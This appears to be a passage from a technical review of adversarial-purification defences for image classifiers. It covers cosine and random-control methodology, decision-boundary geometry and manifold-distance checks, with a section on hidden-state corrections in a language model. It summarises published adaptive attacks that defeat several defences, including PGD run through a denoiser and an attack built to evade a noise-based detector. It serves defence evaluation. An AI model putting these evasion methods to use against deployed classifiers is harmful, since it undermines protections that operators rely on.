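
Liao and colleagues then trained the same U-net to make the classifier's scores for the denoised image match its scores for the clean image. Accuracy on attacked images rose to 75.2% at a perturbation limit of 4 and 69.2% at a limit of 16, and accuracy on clean images was 76.2%. The difference from the clean image at the last layer fell to about the level that random noise caused. But the denoised images had more pixel noise than the attacked images.

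Liao and colleagues also plotted the perturbation each denoiser removed against the true one, value by value, and fitted a straight line. If the line is a least-squares fit through zero, its slope is the fraction a, calculated over all the values together. The slope was below 1 for the denoiser trained on pixels and above 1 for the one trained on scores, with a wide scatter around the line. So the denoiser trained on scores, which was the more successful one, overshot along δ and also moved the images a long way perpendicular to it. They concluded that it partly removed the attacker's noise and partly added a helpful perturbation.

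Their defence won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. Later work also trained denoisers on features, including *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021), whose denoiser learns to close the gap in the features that support each class. But Athalye and Carlini (2018) broke the original defence in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* by running ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as if they were one network. With a limit of 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 0%, and all their targeted attacks succeeded. The removed perturbation had correlated with the true one for attacks computed without the denoiser, but the defence gave no protection against attacks computed through it.

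### Recovering the perturbation itself

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, aimed to recover δ. They estimated it by subtracting a denoiser's output from the attacked image, which gives −c. They measured the distance between the denoised and clean images and checked whether the classifier gave both the same label. They also added the estimated perturbation to the clean image and checked whether the classifier made the same mistake as on the attacked image. A correction that merely moves the attacked image to some other point with the right label should usually fail this last check.

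The experiment used three kinds of attack on five ImageNet classifiers, with 28,000 attacked images for testing. The three denoisers had the same architecture but were trained to match different targets.

| Training target | Distance to the clean image | Same label as the clean image | Estimate reproduces the attack's wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 9.32 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Pixels and the clean image's label | 19.19 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
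| Pixels and both labels | 13.04 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The denoiser whose output was closest to the clean images in pixels restored the fewest correct labels, as in Liao and colleagues' results. The other two restored almost the same number, but the one trained to match both labels produced images closer to the clean ones and reproduced the attack's error more often.

Gong and colleagues also attacked the images again, towards the correct class. They gave this method the correct class, the classifier and the original attack's size limit, which a real defender wouldn't know. The original attack had left the images 20.60 from the clean ones on average. Ten steps of PGD with a limit of 20/255 restored 96.2% of the labels but increased the distance to 27.63. With a limit of 10/255, it restored 82.6% and increased the distance to 22.67. Their own denoiser restored 83.2% in the same comparison and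 reduced the distance to 11.73.

The two methods restored the correct label almost equally often, at 82.6% and 83.2%, but they changed the image in very different ways. Gong and colleagues added each method's estimate of the perturbation to the clean image. The denoiser's estimate reproduced the wrong label 97.4% of the time, while the second attack's estimate did so only 7.2% of the time. This indicates that the second attack restored the correct label without reversing the original perturbation.

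They also ran a useful test with partial attacks, adding 0%, 20%, 40% and so on of the perturbation to the clean image and checking whether the estimate grew in proportion. A denoiser that reverses perturbations should remove little when little was added. The denoiser trained on pixels and the clean label removed far too much. The one trained on both labels generally stayed closest to the true values, though below 40% the pixel-only version had a smaller pixel error.

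A further experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the same denoisers, without retraining, against ten-step PGD at 8/255. The denoiser trained on pixels and the clean label matched the clean image's label in 71.8% of cases but left the images 4.50 from the originals. If these distances are on the 0–1 scale, the attack can't have moved any image by more than 1.74, so the denoised images were at least two and a half times as far from the originals as the attacked images were. The pixel-only denoiser left the images 0.94 from the originals and matched the label in 9.9% of cases.

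The method did much worse when Gong and colleagues computed attacks through their best denoiser, with a limit of 20/255. The share of images with the clean label fell to 36.3%, while the average distance to the clean image was 12.24, slightly less than the 13.04 in the main test. The attacks in the two tests differed, so the distances aren't strictly comparable, but a small pixel error clearly didn't preserve the clean label.

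### Similarity in features and in pixels

*ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines reversal by the classifier's features, the numbers it calculates from an image just before choosing a class. If the attack shifts the features by e, the purifier should shift them by about −e. The paper justifies this with a formula for how a perturbation passes through the network, in which each layer multiplies the incoming error by its slope and adds a term for its curvature. Whether the error grows depends on the slopes.

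ZeroPur needs no training. Blurring an attacked image tends to move its features towards those of the clean image, so ZeroPur first takes ten steps to make the image's features more similar to those of a blurred copy. The blur alone can't take the features all the way back, so another 50 steps move them further in the same direction. A penalty discourages large changes to the image, mainly to protect clean images. With a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 69.6% against a strong set of attacks computed without the purifier, and 92.6% on clean images.

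Liu and colleagues found that the cosine between the features of the processed and clean images rose steadily during the first stage. This is a different quantity from the cosine between c and −δ. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, so there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a very small change to the pixels leaves the features unchanged. Two different corrections can therefore have almost the same effect on the features.

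The chance level also differs between pixels and features. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that cosines between random vectors approach zero after standardisation, which centres the values on zero. Many networks replace negative features with zero, so their features are never centred. For example, if two unrelated vectors are drawn at random from a normal distribution and their negative values are set to zero, their cosine is about 0.32 however many dimensions they have. A cosine of 0.3 may therefore be no higher than chance for features, although it would be far above chance for pixels. Comparing the features of unrelated images gives a suitable baseline.

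ZeroPur's pixel evidence consists of maps of the normalised absolute difference between two versions of an image, shown for several examples. The map of the correction resembles the map of the attack, and Liu and colleagues infer that the purifier works mainly on the regions that the attack changed. The maps support this inference, but they can't show whether the correction reverses the attack, because an absolute difference has no sign. Corrections of −δ and +δ would produce identical maps, and normalising hides the size of each change.

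The results for different correction limits give some indirect evidence of whether ZeroPur reverses the perturbation. When its limit is 0.75 times the attack's, ZeroPur can't fully undo a change of 8/255, the attack's maximum, to any colour value. Accuracy was still 65.9%, compared with 70.3% when the limits were equal, so most of the restored labels didn't require complete reversal. At half the attack's limit, accuracy was only 34.7%. In a harder test, the attacker ran the purifier when computing scores but treated it as if it changed nothing when computing gradients. Accuracy on ResNet-18 fell to about 39.5%, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective against such attacks.

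### How a cosine can mislead

Averaging a over images can hide corrections that are too small or too large. If a is 0.4 for half of the images and 1.6 for the other half, the mean is 1, which looks like perfect reversal although no image was restored. Fitting a single line to the values of many images, as Liao and colleagues did, has the same weakness. Plotting a against ‖r‖/‖δ‖ for each image shows such cases, especially if different colours mark the images that did and didn't regain their correct label.

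Sign-based steps need care because they discard the size of each gradient value. PGD and ZeroPur both move every colour value by the same amount, up or down. If the attack and the correction each change all values equally, their cosine depends only on the share of values that the correction moves back towards the original. A cosine of 0.1 means that it moves 55% of them in the right direction, compared with 50% by chance. ZeroPur's usual limit is 1.25 times the attack's. If both used their full limits everywhere, the correction would have to move more than 81% of the values in the right direction to bring the image closer to the original. Comparing a sign-based step with one that keeps the gradient's sizes also lowers the cosine. For a gradient with normally distributed values, the cosine between the gradient and its own signs is only about 0.8.

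Clipping can make even a random correction partly oppose δ. Colour values have to stay between 0 and 1, so if an attack has raised a value to 1, any later change must lower it. Clipping can also make the measured reversal smaller. If the clean value was already 1, the attack can only have lowered it, and clipping limits how far a correction can raise it again. The experimenter should calculate δ and c from the final clipped images, then repeat the calculation without values at 0 or 1.

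A high cosine may also arise because the attack and the correction use the same gradients. If a defence lowers the loss by following a gradient similar to the one PGD used to raise it, c will tend to oppose δ even though the defence has no information about the original image. This is especially relevant to defences that attack the input a second time. One check is to use an attack that was computed on a different network but still fools the defended classifier. If the cosine drops sharply while the recovery rate stays about the same, the alignment came mainly from the shared gradients.

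Finally, several perturbations can cause the same error. In the three-coordinate example, both (−0.1, −0.4, 0) and (0, −0.425, 0.5) reduce the margin from 1 to −0.7, yet their cosine is 0.63. If a denoiser estimated one when the attacker had used the other, its estimate would still reproduce the wrong label, so it would pass Gong and colleagues' test without recovering δ. To check for this, the experimenter can attack the same image twice with PGD, whose random starting point gives a different perturbation each time, and compare the correction c for the first attack with both perturbations. If c opposes the second perturbation as strongly as the first, it counteracts what the attacks on that image have in common, and the cosine is not evidence that the defence has recovered the particular perturbation it was given.

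## Comparing the correction with matched random changes

A correction may restore the correct label because of its direction, or only because the attacked input lay so close to the decision boundary that many changes of that size would have worked. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter adds random changes of the same length as the correction to each attacked image. If the defence restores 40% of labels and the random changes restore 38%, the correction's direction made almost no difference, but it mattered if the random changes restore only 1%.

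A large gap between the correction and random changes doesn't show that the correction's direction was −δ. Gong and colleagues' second attack towards the correct class restored most labels while moving the images further from the originals, and it would easily have outperformed random changes. The test therefore needs the cosine and the distance to the clean input as well as the random control.

### What each control rules out

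A random vector can match the correction's length and still differ from it in other ways that affect the classifier, so one control is rarely enough.

| Change added to the attacked image | How to make it | Conclusion if it restores about as many labels as the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Draw one normally distributed number per colour value and rescale the result to the length of c | Most changes of this size would have done as well |
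| Random direction perpendicular to δ | Subtract the part of a random vector that lies along δ, then rescale | The label can return without any removal of the perturbation |
| Noise with the correction's frequency spectrum | Keep the strength of each spatial frequency in c and randomise its position | The smoothness or graininess of the correction is enough |
| Borrowed correction | Take the defence's correction for another attacked image and rescale it | The defence adds a pattern that doesn't depend on the particular image |

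The frequency-matched control uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The experimenter keeps the amplitudes of c, shifts the phases at random and converts the result back into colour values. The sum of the squared values stays the same, so the length does too. Applying the same shifts to all three colours preserves how they vary together. This control matters because a denoiser's corrections may be much smoother than ordinary noise, and a classifier may react more strongly to smooth changes than to grainy ones.

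Borrowed corrections are most useful when some come from images of the same true class and others from images of different classes. If same-class corrections restore many more labels than other-class corrections do, the defence is probably adding features typical of the class, which would help any image of that class.

The experimenter should also run the defence on clean images and on images with random noise of the same length as δ. If the defence's corrections are as long on clean images as on attacked ones, their length doesn't depend on the attack. The noisy images show whether the defence responds specifically to attacks or to any disturbance of that size. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 images, defended accuracy was 89% on clean images and 76.5% on attacked ones. If it were 88% on noisy images, nearly all of the loss under attack would come from the perturbation's direction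 rather than its size.

All of these comparisons need a positive control, and −δ scaled to the length of c should work as one. If even this change restores few labels, the correction is the wrong length for the test, and a low recovery rate for random changes means little. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) moved in a straight line from clean CIFAR-10 images to versions attacked with PGD, and the label changed after 43% of the distance on average. A step back along −δ would therefore typically need to cover 57% of the perturbation to restore the label.

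A correction can also be too long. If c is three times as long as δ, the scaled control passes the clean image and ends at x − 2δ, where the label may be wrong again. The experimenter should therefore also test −δ at its original length. This restores the correct label for every image counted in the recovery rate, since the rate includes only images whose clean versions the classifier labelled correctly.

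### How often a random step crosses the boundary

Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and that the attacked input lies at depth h past it, so that the shortest way back to the correct class has length h. A random step of length s moves the input back by s times the cosine between the step and that shortest path. Since the cosine of a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d and is close to normally distributed when d is large, the distance moved is about sZ/√d, where Z is a standard normal variable, and

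P(crossing) ≈ P( Z > h√d / s ).

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is 55.4. If an input is at a depth of 0.01 and the step has length 0.55, about half the length of a typical attack at the 8/255 limit, then h√d/s is 0.01 × 55.4 / 0.55, or 1.01. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.01 about 16% of the time. The next table gives the probability for other depths and lengths.

| Depth past the boundary | Step of 0.55 | Step of 1.1 | Step of 5.5 |
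|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46% | 48% | 49.6% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 31% | 46% |
| 0.05 | Below one in a million | 0.6% | 31% |
| 0.1 | Practically zero | Below one in a million | 16% |

The probability stays below one half for any step length, because h is positive and Z is equally likely to be positive or negative. With more than two classes, some steps move the input into a third class, which lowers the recovery rate further.

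A step in a well-chosen direction does far better than a random one. A step of length s from depth h crosses the boundary if its cosine with the shortest path exceeds h/s. At a depth of 0.1, a step of 0.55 needs a cosine of only 0.18, but that is ten standard deviations above the average for random directions, so a random step almost never crosses.

The formula also shows why the perpendicular control is useful. A random vector has only about 1.8% of its length along δ, so removing that component hardly changes the vector. But if δ is perpendicular to a flat boundary, only that component can move the input back across it, and removing it lowers the crossing probability in the example from 16% to zero. If δ has a cosine of 0.8 with the shortest path, the probability falls to about 5%. A perpendicular control that still restores many labels shows either that the boundary curves or that δ is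 poorly aligned with the shortest path back.

Frequency matching can have the opposite effect. If the random change and the shortest path both lie among the same 300 smooth patterns, the effective dimension is 300 and the crossing probability in the example rises from 16% to 38%. A comparison with ordinary noise would then underestimate how often a random change could cross the boundary.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value, the typical length is σ√d, so the formula reduces to P(Z > h/σ). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the same relation to infer distance from an error rate. If a linear model makes errors on 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ is 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Z exceeds 2.33 in 1% of draws. The paper found that this calculation also predicted the distance well for neural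 networks. In a recovery test, the experimenter can add fresh noise to many copies of an attacked image and estimate its depth from the share of restored labels.

If random changes restore more than half of the labels, a flat boundary can't explain the result. The boundary must curve around many of the attacked inputs, so that the wrong class occupies a narrow region and most directions lead out of it. For example, if the wrong class were a thin slab with a boundary 0.01 away on either side, a random step of 5.5 would leave it 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues' uniform noise raised accuracy to about 75% on images attacked with DeepFool. Since the noise was equally likely to raise or lower each value, it could have restored at most half of the labels if the boundary were flat, apart from small effects of clipping. The boundary near those images was therefore probably curved.

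Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how flat real boundaries are and proved that when the curvature is small enough, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is roughly √d times the shortest distance. For the ImageNet networks they tested, √d is about 400, so random noise large enough to change the label is plainly visible. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise and confirmed it on deep networks.

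Fawzi and colleagues also considered the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. Their theory predicts that the distance to the boundary then falls to √(d/m) times the shortest distance in any direction. They checked this on four networks with 1,000 images each. When m was 1% of d, the measured distances averaged 4% to 10% more than predicted. In their plots, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where the regions of two other classes met.

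These results affect the choice of control for any defence that searches for its correction. In a CIFAR-10 image, a step along the best direction within a random 1% of the dimensions crosses the boundary at about 10 times the depth, compared with 55 times for a single random direction. A search could therefore easily beat the random control without using any information about δ. A fairer control would run the same search within a random subspace.

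### Noise can reveal a label without restoring it

Fawzi and colleagues measured distances from clean images, but the region around an attacked image can be different. Roth and colleagues averaged the probability of the true class across planes that each contained δ and a random direction perpendicular to it. The attacked image lay inside a cone-shaped region, which they called an adversarial cone, with the true class on either side.

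Noise changes the scores of a clean image in no particular direction, but it tends to raise the score of an attacked image's true class. Roth and colleagues used this pattern to detect and correct attacks. For each input, their method makes 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise, and measures how much the score of every other class rises relative to the class the model chose. If the rise for some class exceeds the typical value for clean images by more than a threshold, the method flags the input as attacked and can propose that class as the correct label. A more accurate version passes all the rises to a small classifier trained on attacked images.

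On Roth and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network, PGD with a limit of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 2.6%. The trained version of their method raised it to 92.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. But when they added increasing amounts of noise, the probability of the true class at first rose faster than that of any other class and never became the highest. They conclude that adding noise alone doesn't recover the true class in general.

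This agrees with the flat-boundary formula, because the attacked images weren't close to the boundary. Their average distance from it was 0.37, compared with 0.27 for clean images. In the same units, a random step would need a length of about 20 to have a 16% chance of crossing a flat boundary at that distance. The method succeeds by combining small changes in the scores of many noisy copies. It produces a label but no corrected image, so its success isn't evidence that noise reverses the perturbation.

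Whether noise favours the true class also depends on the attack. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested the method on a different CIFAR-10 network with targeted attacks. Under an ordinary attack, the true class was on average the most likely one over a range of noise strengths, so plain noise would have restored many of those labels. They then designed an attack that makes the scores of the attacked image and its noisy copies match the average scores of clean and noisy images from the target class. Under this attack, the true class was not the most likely one at any noise strength. With the method set to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, the share of attacks it detected at one noise strength fell from 99.9% to 2.2%.

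Both attacks stayed within 8/255 and fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time, so a perturbation's size and success rate don't determine how random noise will affect it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) cites later work that criticised the method for assuming that a test built for certain adversarial examples would work for all of them. In a recovery test, the experimenter has to repeat the random controls for every attack, using the same attacked images that the defence receives.

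### Matched controls in a language model

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, applied matched controls to language models that answer a question correctly but fail on a reworded version. Their main experiments used the 64-layer model Qwen3-32B and 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Each question came with six published rewordings, such as a change of sentence structure or an added red herring. The model answered 399 of the original questions correctly and failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewordings. Nobody had optimised these rewordings to fool the model, so the results may not carry over to adversarial attacks.

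At every layer, the model represents each position in the text by a list of numbers called a hidden state. Hu and colleagues took the state at the end of the question after layer 54, for both the original (clean) question and its rewording. The difference between these states serves as δ. In 72 failed cases, twelve for each type of rewording, they moved the reworded state halfway towards the clean one and let the model finish its calculation. For comparison, they made eight random changes of equal length to each state, and eight more that were also perpendicular to the direction of the clean state.

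| Change to the hidden state | Average change in margin | Correct answers restored |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway towards the clean state | +2.153 | 51.4% |
| Random direction, equal length | +0.013 | 2.78% |
| Random perpendicular direction, equal length | −0.005 | 1.56% |

The step towards the clean state raised the margin more than the average random change in 70 of the 72 cases and more than the average perpendicular change in all 72. The size of the change therefore explains very little of the recovery.

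These corrections use the known clean state, which a real defender would not have, so they are positive controls rather than a deployable defence. The equivalent for an attacked image would be to subtract half of the true δ and compare this with random changes half as long as δ. The study shows that the direction of a correction can matter a great deal, but it does not show that any defence can find the right one.

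In a related experiment on 187 failed rewordings, moving the state a quarter of the way back to the clean state restored 17.6% of the answers, moving it halfway restored 51.3%, and replacing it completely restored 80.7%. The remaining failures persisted because the model could still use the hidden states at all the other positions in the reworded text. A correction at this position that restored 70% of the answers should therefore be judged against the positive control's ceiling of about 81%.

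Stricter matching can raise the random baseline. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues measured the difference between the clean and reworded states after layer 52 and again after layer 54. They split the later difference into a part along the earlier one and a part perpendicular to it. For 44 failed rewordings, they replaced the direction of the perpendicular part with one from a successful rewording of the same question, keeping the lengths of both parts. This restored 75.0% of the answers. Random controls that rotated the perpendicular part by the same angle restored about 38.6%, far more than the 2.78% in the first experiment. One likely reason is that rotating this part in any direction removes some of what caused the failure. A comparison with unrestricted random changes would have greatly overstated the advantage of the borrowed direction.

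The same method can test an image correction. The experimenter keeps the part of c along −δ and replaces the perpendicular part r with a random perpendicular vector of the same length. The new change has the same length as c and the same cosine with −δ, and it leaves the image at the same distance from the original. If it restores as many labels as c, the particular direction of r did not help restore them.

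Hu and colleagues also used a mirror-image control, which keeps the useful part of a correction and reverses the perpendicular part. They tested it on another model, Gemma 4 31B, with corrections borrowed from other questions. When these came from other types of rewording, the mirror images brought the model's later states closer to the clean ones than the borrowed corrections did in 38 of 48 cases. Hu and colleagues had expected the opposite. Neither restored many answers. Random changes of equal length had badly disrupted answers that Gemma previously got right, so a random control may restore few answers partly because it damages the input. If so, a borrowed correction or its mirror image is a fairer comparison.

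### Corrections borrowed from other questions

Later experiments changed one component inside Qwen3-32B, the attention output of a layer. This component brings in information from other positions in the text. The first experiment found no clear benefit. Hu and colleagues chose the component for each type of rewording using other questions and other types, then tested it on 244 rewordings of 85 questions from ReClor, a benchmark of logical reading comprehension. The correction replaced the component's output for the reworded question with its output for the original. Its average effects on the margin, compared with matched random changes, were −0.07, 0.03 and 0.09 for the three types of rewording, and every confidence interval included zero. Only three of the 244 rewordings had caused failures, and the correction restored the correct answer in none of them.

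The same correction brought the later hidden state about 10% closer to the clean state on average, so a smaller distance again didn't guarantee a better answer. Further analysis of the questions used to choose the component suggested that this happens because some rewordings make a question easier for the model, and moving their states back towards the original removes that advantage. An average over all rewordings mixes these cases with the failures that the correction helps.

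Hu and colleagues therefore wrote a new rule for choosing the component, based on its effect in failed cases, and finalised it before collecting rewordings of 250 other questions. The rewordings produced 27 failures. Corrections towards the clean output restored 13 of the 27 answers, while 108 matched random changes, four for each failure, restored none. Across all rewordings, including those the model answered correctly, the average benefit was still unclear. The positive result therefore applies to failures and doesn't overturn the earlier negative one.

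Even a correction that beats random changes might merely push the model towards a particular answer letter. In a small check, Hu and colleagues rearranged the options so that the correct letter changed from D to B, then applied a correction from the old arrangement. The model went back to D and got the question wrong. They then tested each question with its options in four different orders, and found 37 failures among questions whose clean versions the model answered correctly in every order. For each failure, they compared its own correction with corrections taken from other questions and adjusted to the same length.

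| Correction | Answers restored |
|---|---|
| From the same question and option order | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Borrowed, same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Borrowed, different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 |

The same-letter corrections did better than random ones, so part of the effect may be a general push towards the right letter. But they restored far fewer answers than the question's own correction.

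### Drawing the random changes and analysing the results

A single random change per image gives a noisy result, so the experimenter should average several. Counting an image as recovered if any of the random changes works would inflate the recovery rate, because if each has a 16% chance of restoring the label, at least one of eight will do so 75% of the time. The best of several draws is a suitable control only for a defence that also tries several corrections and keeps the best. Averaging eight draws over many images is usually enough to estimate a recovery rate, but estimating the depth of a single image takes more draws. At a true rate of 16%, the standard error for one image is 13 percentage points with eight draws and about 2 points with 256.

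The correction should be compared with random changes to the same image. If the defence restores a label and two of eight random changes also restore it, the difference for that image is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Averaging these differences prevents images that are easy to restore from favouring either side, because every image receives both the correction and the random changes. The same calculation works for changes in margin, which can reveal a consistent difference even when few labels change. If the defence uses random numbers, its result for each image should also be an average over several runs.

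Repeated draws don't count as independent evidence. The 148 random changes in the option-order experiment belonged to 37 failures, which came from only 23 original questions. Hu and colleagues allowed for this with a bootstrap. They repeatedly sampled the original questions with replacement, keeping all results from the same question together, and recalculated the average difference each time. In the experiment with 72 cases, the step towards the clean state improved the margin by 2.14 more than random changes did, with a 95% interval from 1.73 to 2.59. For images, the experimenter should likewise keep all attacks, corrections and random draws for the same original image together.

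The same caution applies to a count of zero. If 108 random changes were independent and none succeeded, their true success rate would probably be below about 3%. These changes came from 27 failures on 21 questions, so they are not fully independent and the uncertainty is greater.

The experimenter should choose the controls before seeing the labels they produce. Otherwise, the experimenter could easily replace a random change that happened to work, or drop an image for which the comparison looks unfavourable. In their later tests, Hu and colleagues decided which cases met their matching rules before reading the model's answers after the edits. They kept or excluded each correction together with all its controls. In the option-order test, the lengths of the corrections and their controls differed by less than 0.4%. When limited numerical precision left no usable cases for one planned comparison,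 they reported the result as unavailable rather than as zero.

They also decided in advance that a type of rewording needed at least twenty failed questions to support a firm conclusion. None of the types in the two later tests had that many, so the results of 13 out of 27 and 16 out of 37 are more useful as evidence that direction matters than as estimates of how often such a correction works.

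## Checking whether the corrected input lies on the data manifold

The cosine and the random controls show how a correction moves an input, but not whether the result resembles natural data. Checking that requires a way to measure distance from the data manifold.

Close to any one point, a smooth manifold is nearly flat, much as the ground looks flat to someone standing on it. The directions that run along the manifold at that point are its tangent directions, and those at right angles to all of them are its normal directions. In a d-dimensional space, a manifold of k dimensions has k independent tangent directions and d − k normal ones. A perturbation of a point on the manifold therefore splits into two perpendicular parts:

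δ = δ_T + δ_N, with ‖δ‖² = ‖δ_T‖² + ‖δ_N‖².

If the panda turns its head slightly, the picture changes in a roughly tangent direction. Faint static changes it mostly in normal directions.

An input's distance from the manifold is its distance to the nearest point on the manifold, called its projection. When the perturbation is small compared with the manifold's radius of curvature, this distance is about ‖δ_N‖, the length of the perturbation's component normal to the manifold.

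Normal directions far outnumber tangent ones, so a random vector has on average only k/d of its squared length in tangent directions, where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is that of the input space. Liu and Wei cite an estimate of about 30 dimensions for CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's. Random noise on such an image would have 99% of its squared length in normal directions. A report that attacks are "almost perpendicular" to the manifold therefore means little without a comparison with random noise.

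Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural photographs, so every test of a real purifier uses a stand-in for it. Four stand-ins are common, and each can give misleading results.

### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder, like the one in Liao and colleagues' experiment, rebuilds each image from a short code. If the code has k numbers, the images the network can build form a surface of at most k dimensions. The experimenter takes the distance between an input and its rebuilt version as the input's distance to the manifold.

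The rebuilt version is often too inaccurate for perturbations this small. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trained an autoencoder with a 128-number code on CIFAR-10's planes and cars. Its rebuilt test images were 7.88 from the originals on average, whereas an attack needed a length of only about 0.30 to change the label. If such an attack were at right angles to the existing gap, it would raise the reconstruction error from 7.88 to 7.886. (The paper also gives a mean squared error of 0.0001. Averaged over colour values, this would mean a distance of only 0.55, so the two figures don't agree, but even 0.55 is more than the attack's length.)

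Comparing reconstruction errors between versions of the same image helps, because much of the error caused by the image's content cancels. But autoencoders usually reconstruct smooth images better than detailed ones, so a purifier that only blurs its input may appear to move it closer to the manifold.

Shamir and colleagues used their autoencoder mainly to find tangent directions. They changed each number in an image's code slightly and recorded how the rebuilt image changed. These changes approximate the tangent directions, and projecting a perturbation onto their span gives δ_T. The method assumes that the directions found at the rebuilt image also hold at the original, which is less certain the further apart the two images are.

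### Nearest-neighbour distance

Another approach measures the distance from an input to the closest clean images in a reference set. The distance is usually computed from a network's features instead of pixels, so an image shifted sideways by one pixel stays close to its neighbours.

With too few reference images, the distance from a corrected input to its nearest reference image can be large even if the input is on the manifold. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. Although the sphere was the manifold and every point lay on it, the closest two points were 1.25 apart.

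The choice of features also matters. A successful attack moves an image's features in the classifier towards those of the wrong class, which may have many clean examples nearby, so an attacked image can look ordinary by this measure. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), a paper on a diffusion purifier, measures the distance between each purified image and its original in the classifier's features. It rejects pixel distance because an attacked image can be close to the original in pixels and still get the wrong label. But distance in the defended classifier's features partly repeats what the label already shows, so features from an unrelated network give a more independent check.

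### Likelihood under a generative model

Some generative models can calculate a probability density, called the likelihood, for any image. A high likelihood seems like a natural sign that the image is on the manifold.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed how badly a likelihood check can fail. They trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They report likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house number a density around 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Other types of model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods, including PixelCNN, the type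 that PixelDefend uses. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is especially common when the unfamiliar images are "simpler" than the training images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that natural inputs need not be where the density is highest. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest when all of them are zero, but almost every draw lies at a distance of about 55 from that point. The all-zero image has a log-density 0.72 bits per number higher than a typical draw, even though sampling would never produce it.

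A likelihood test should therefore flag values that are too high as well as values that are too low. Song and colleagues used a one-sided test for PixelDefend. With N training images, their p-value is

p = (number of training images with a density no higher than the input's + 1) / (N + 1).

An image with an abnormally high density gets a p-value near 1 and passes the test. PixelDefend works by raising the density, so the test can't detect when PixelDefend has raised it too much.

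Likelihood may still be useful for comparing versions of the same image, since Song and colleagues' model gave attacked images densities several orders of magnitude below those of clean ones. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) also recommends comparing the likelihoods of the training images with those of images the model generates, because a large difference is a sign of a poor fit.

### The denoiser's residual

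Suppose that someone adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x and gets y. The best possible denoiser D, in terms of average squared error, returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each is. The change it makes, its residual, satisfies

D(y) − y = σ² ∇ log p_σ(y),

where p_σ is the density of noisy images. The gradient on the right is called the score, and it points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest.

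The identity, known as Tweedie's formula, follows from writing the density p_σ(y) as an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean image x. Differentiating a bump with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². Dividing the averaged derivative by p_σ(y) turns the weights into the probabilities of each x given y, which gives (D(y) − y)/σ². Yoon and colleagues use this identity to train a network s so that y + σ²s(y) is as close as possible to x.

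If the manifold is nearly flat and σ is suitable, the residual's length is close to the distance to the manifold. When the data are normally distributed in some direction with standard deviation s, the best denoiser removes a fraction σ²/(s² + σ²) of a point's displacement from the mean in that direction. Perpendicular to the manifold, the data don't vary, so it removes the whole displacement. In a direction where s is ten times σ, it removes about 1%.

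An input far from the data can still have a small residual. For example, if the data form two equal clusters at 1 and −1, symmetry makes the residual zero at the midpoint, which may be far from any data. The residual also depends on σ, since a denoiser designed for strong noise may remove fine detail from clean images and so give them a large residual.

The check can also be circular if it uses the same network as the purifier. Yoon and colleagues move an image along the score in small steps and stop when the score's length falls below 0.001. In their histograms, natural and attacked images have visibly different score lengths, so the score is useful for detecting attacks. But after purification, a short score from the same network may only show that the algorithm reached its stopping point. The tester should therefore use a different model.

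### Scores for a whole set of images

Many papers on purification report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two sets of images. It takes the features of every image from a network called Inception, fits a normal distribution to each set, and calculates

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) ),

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the features.

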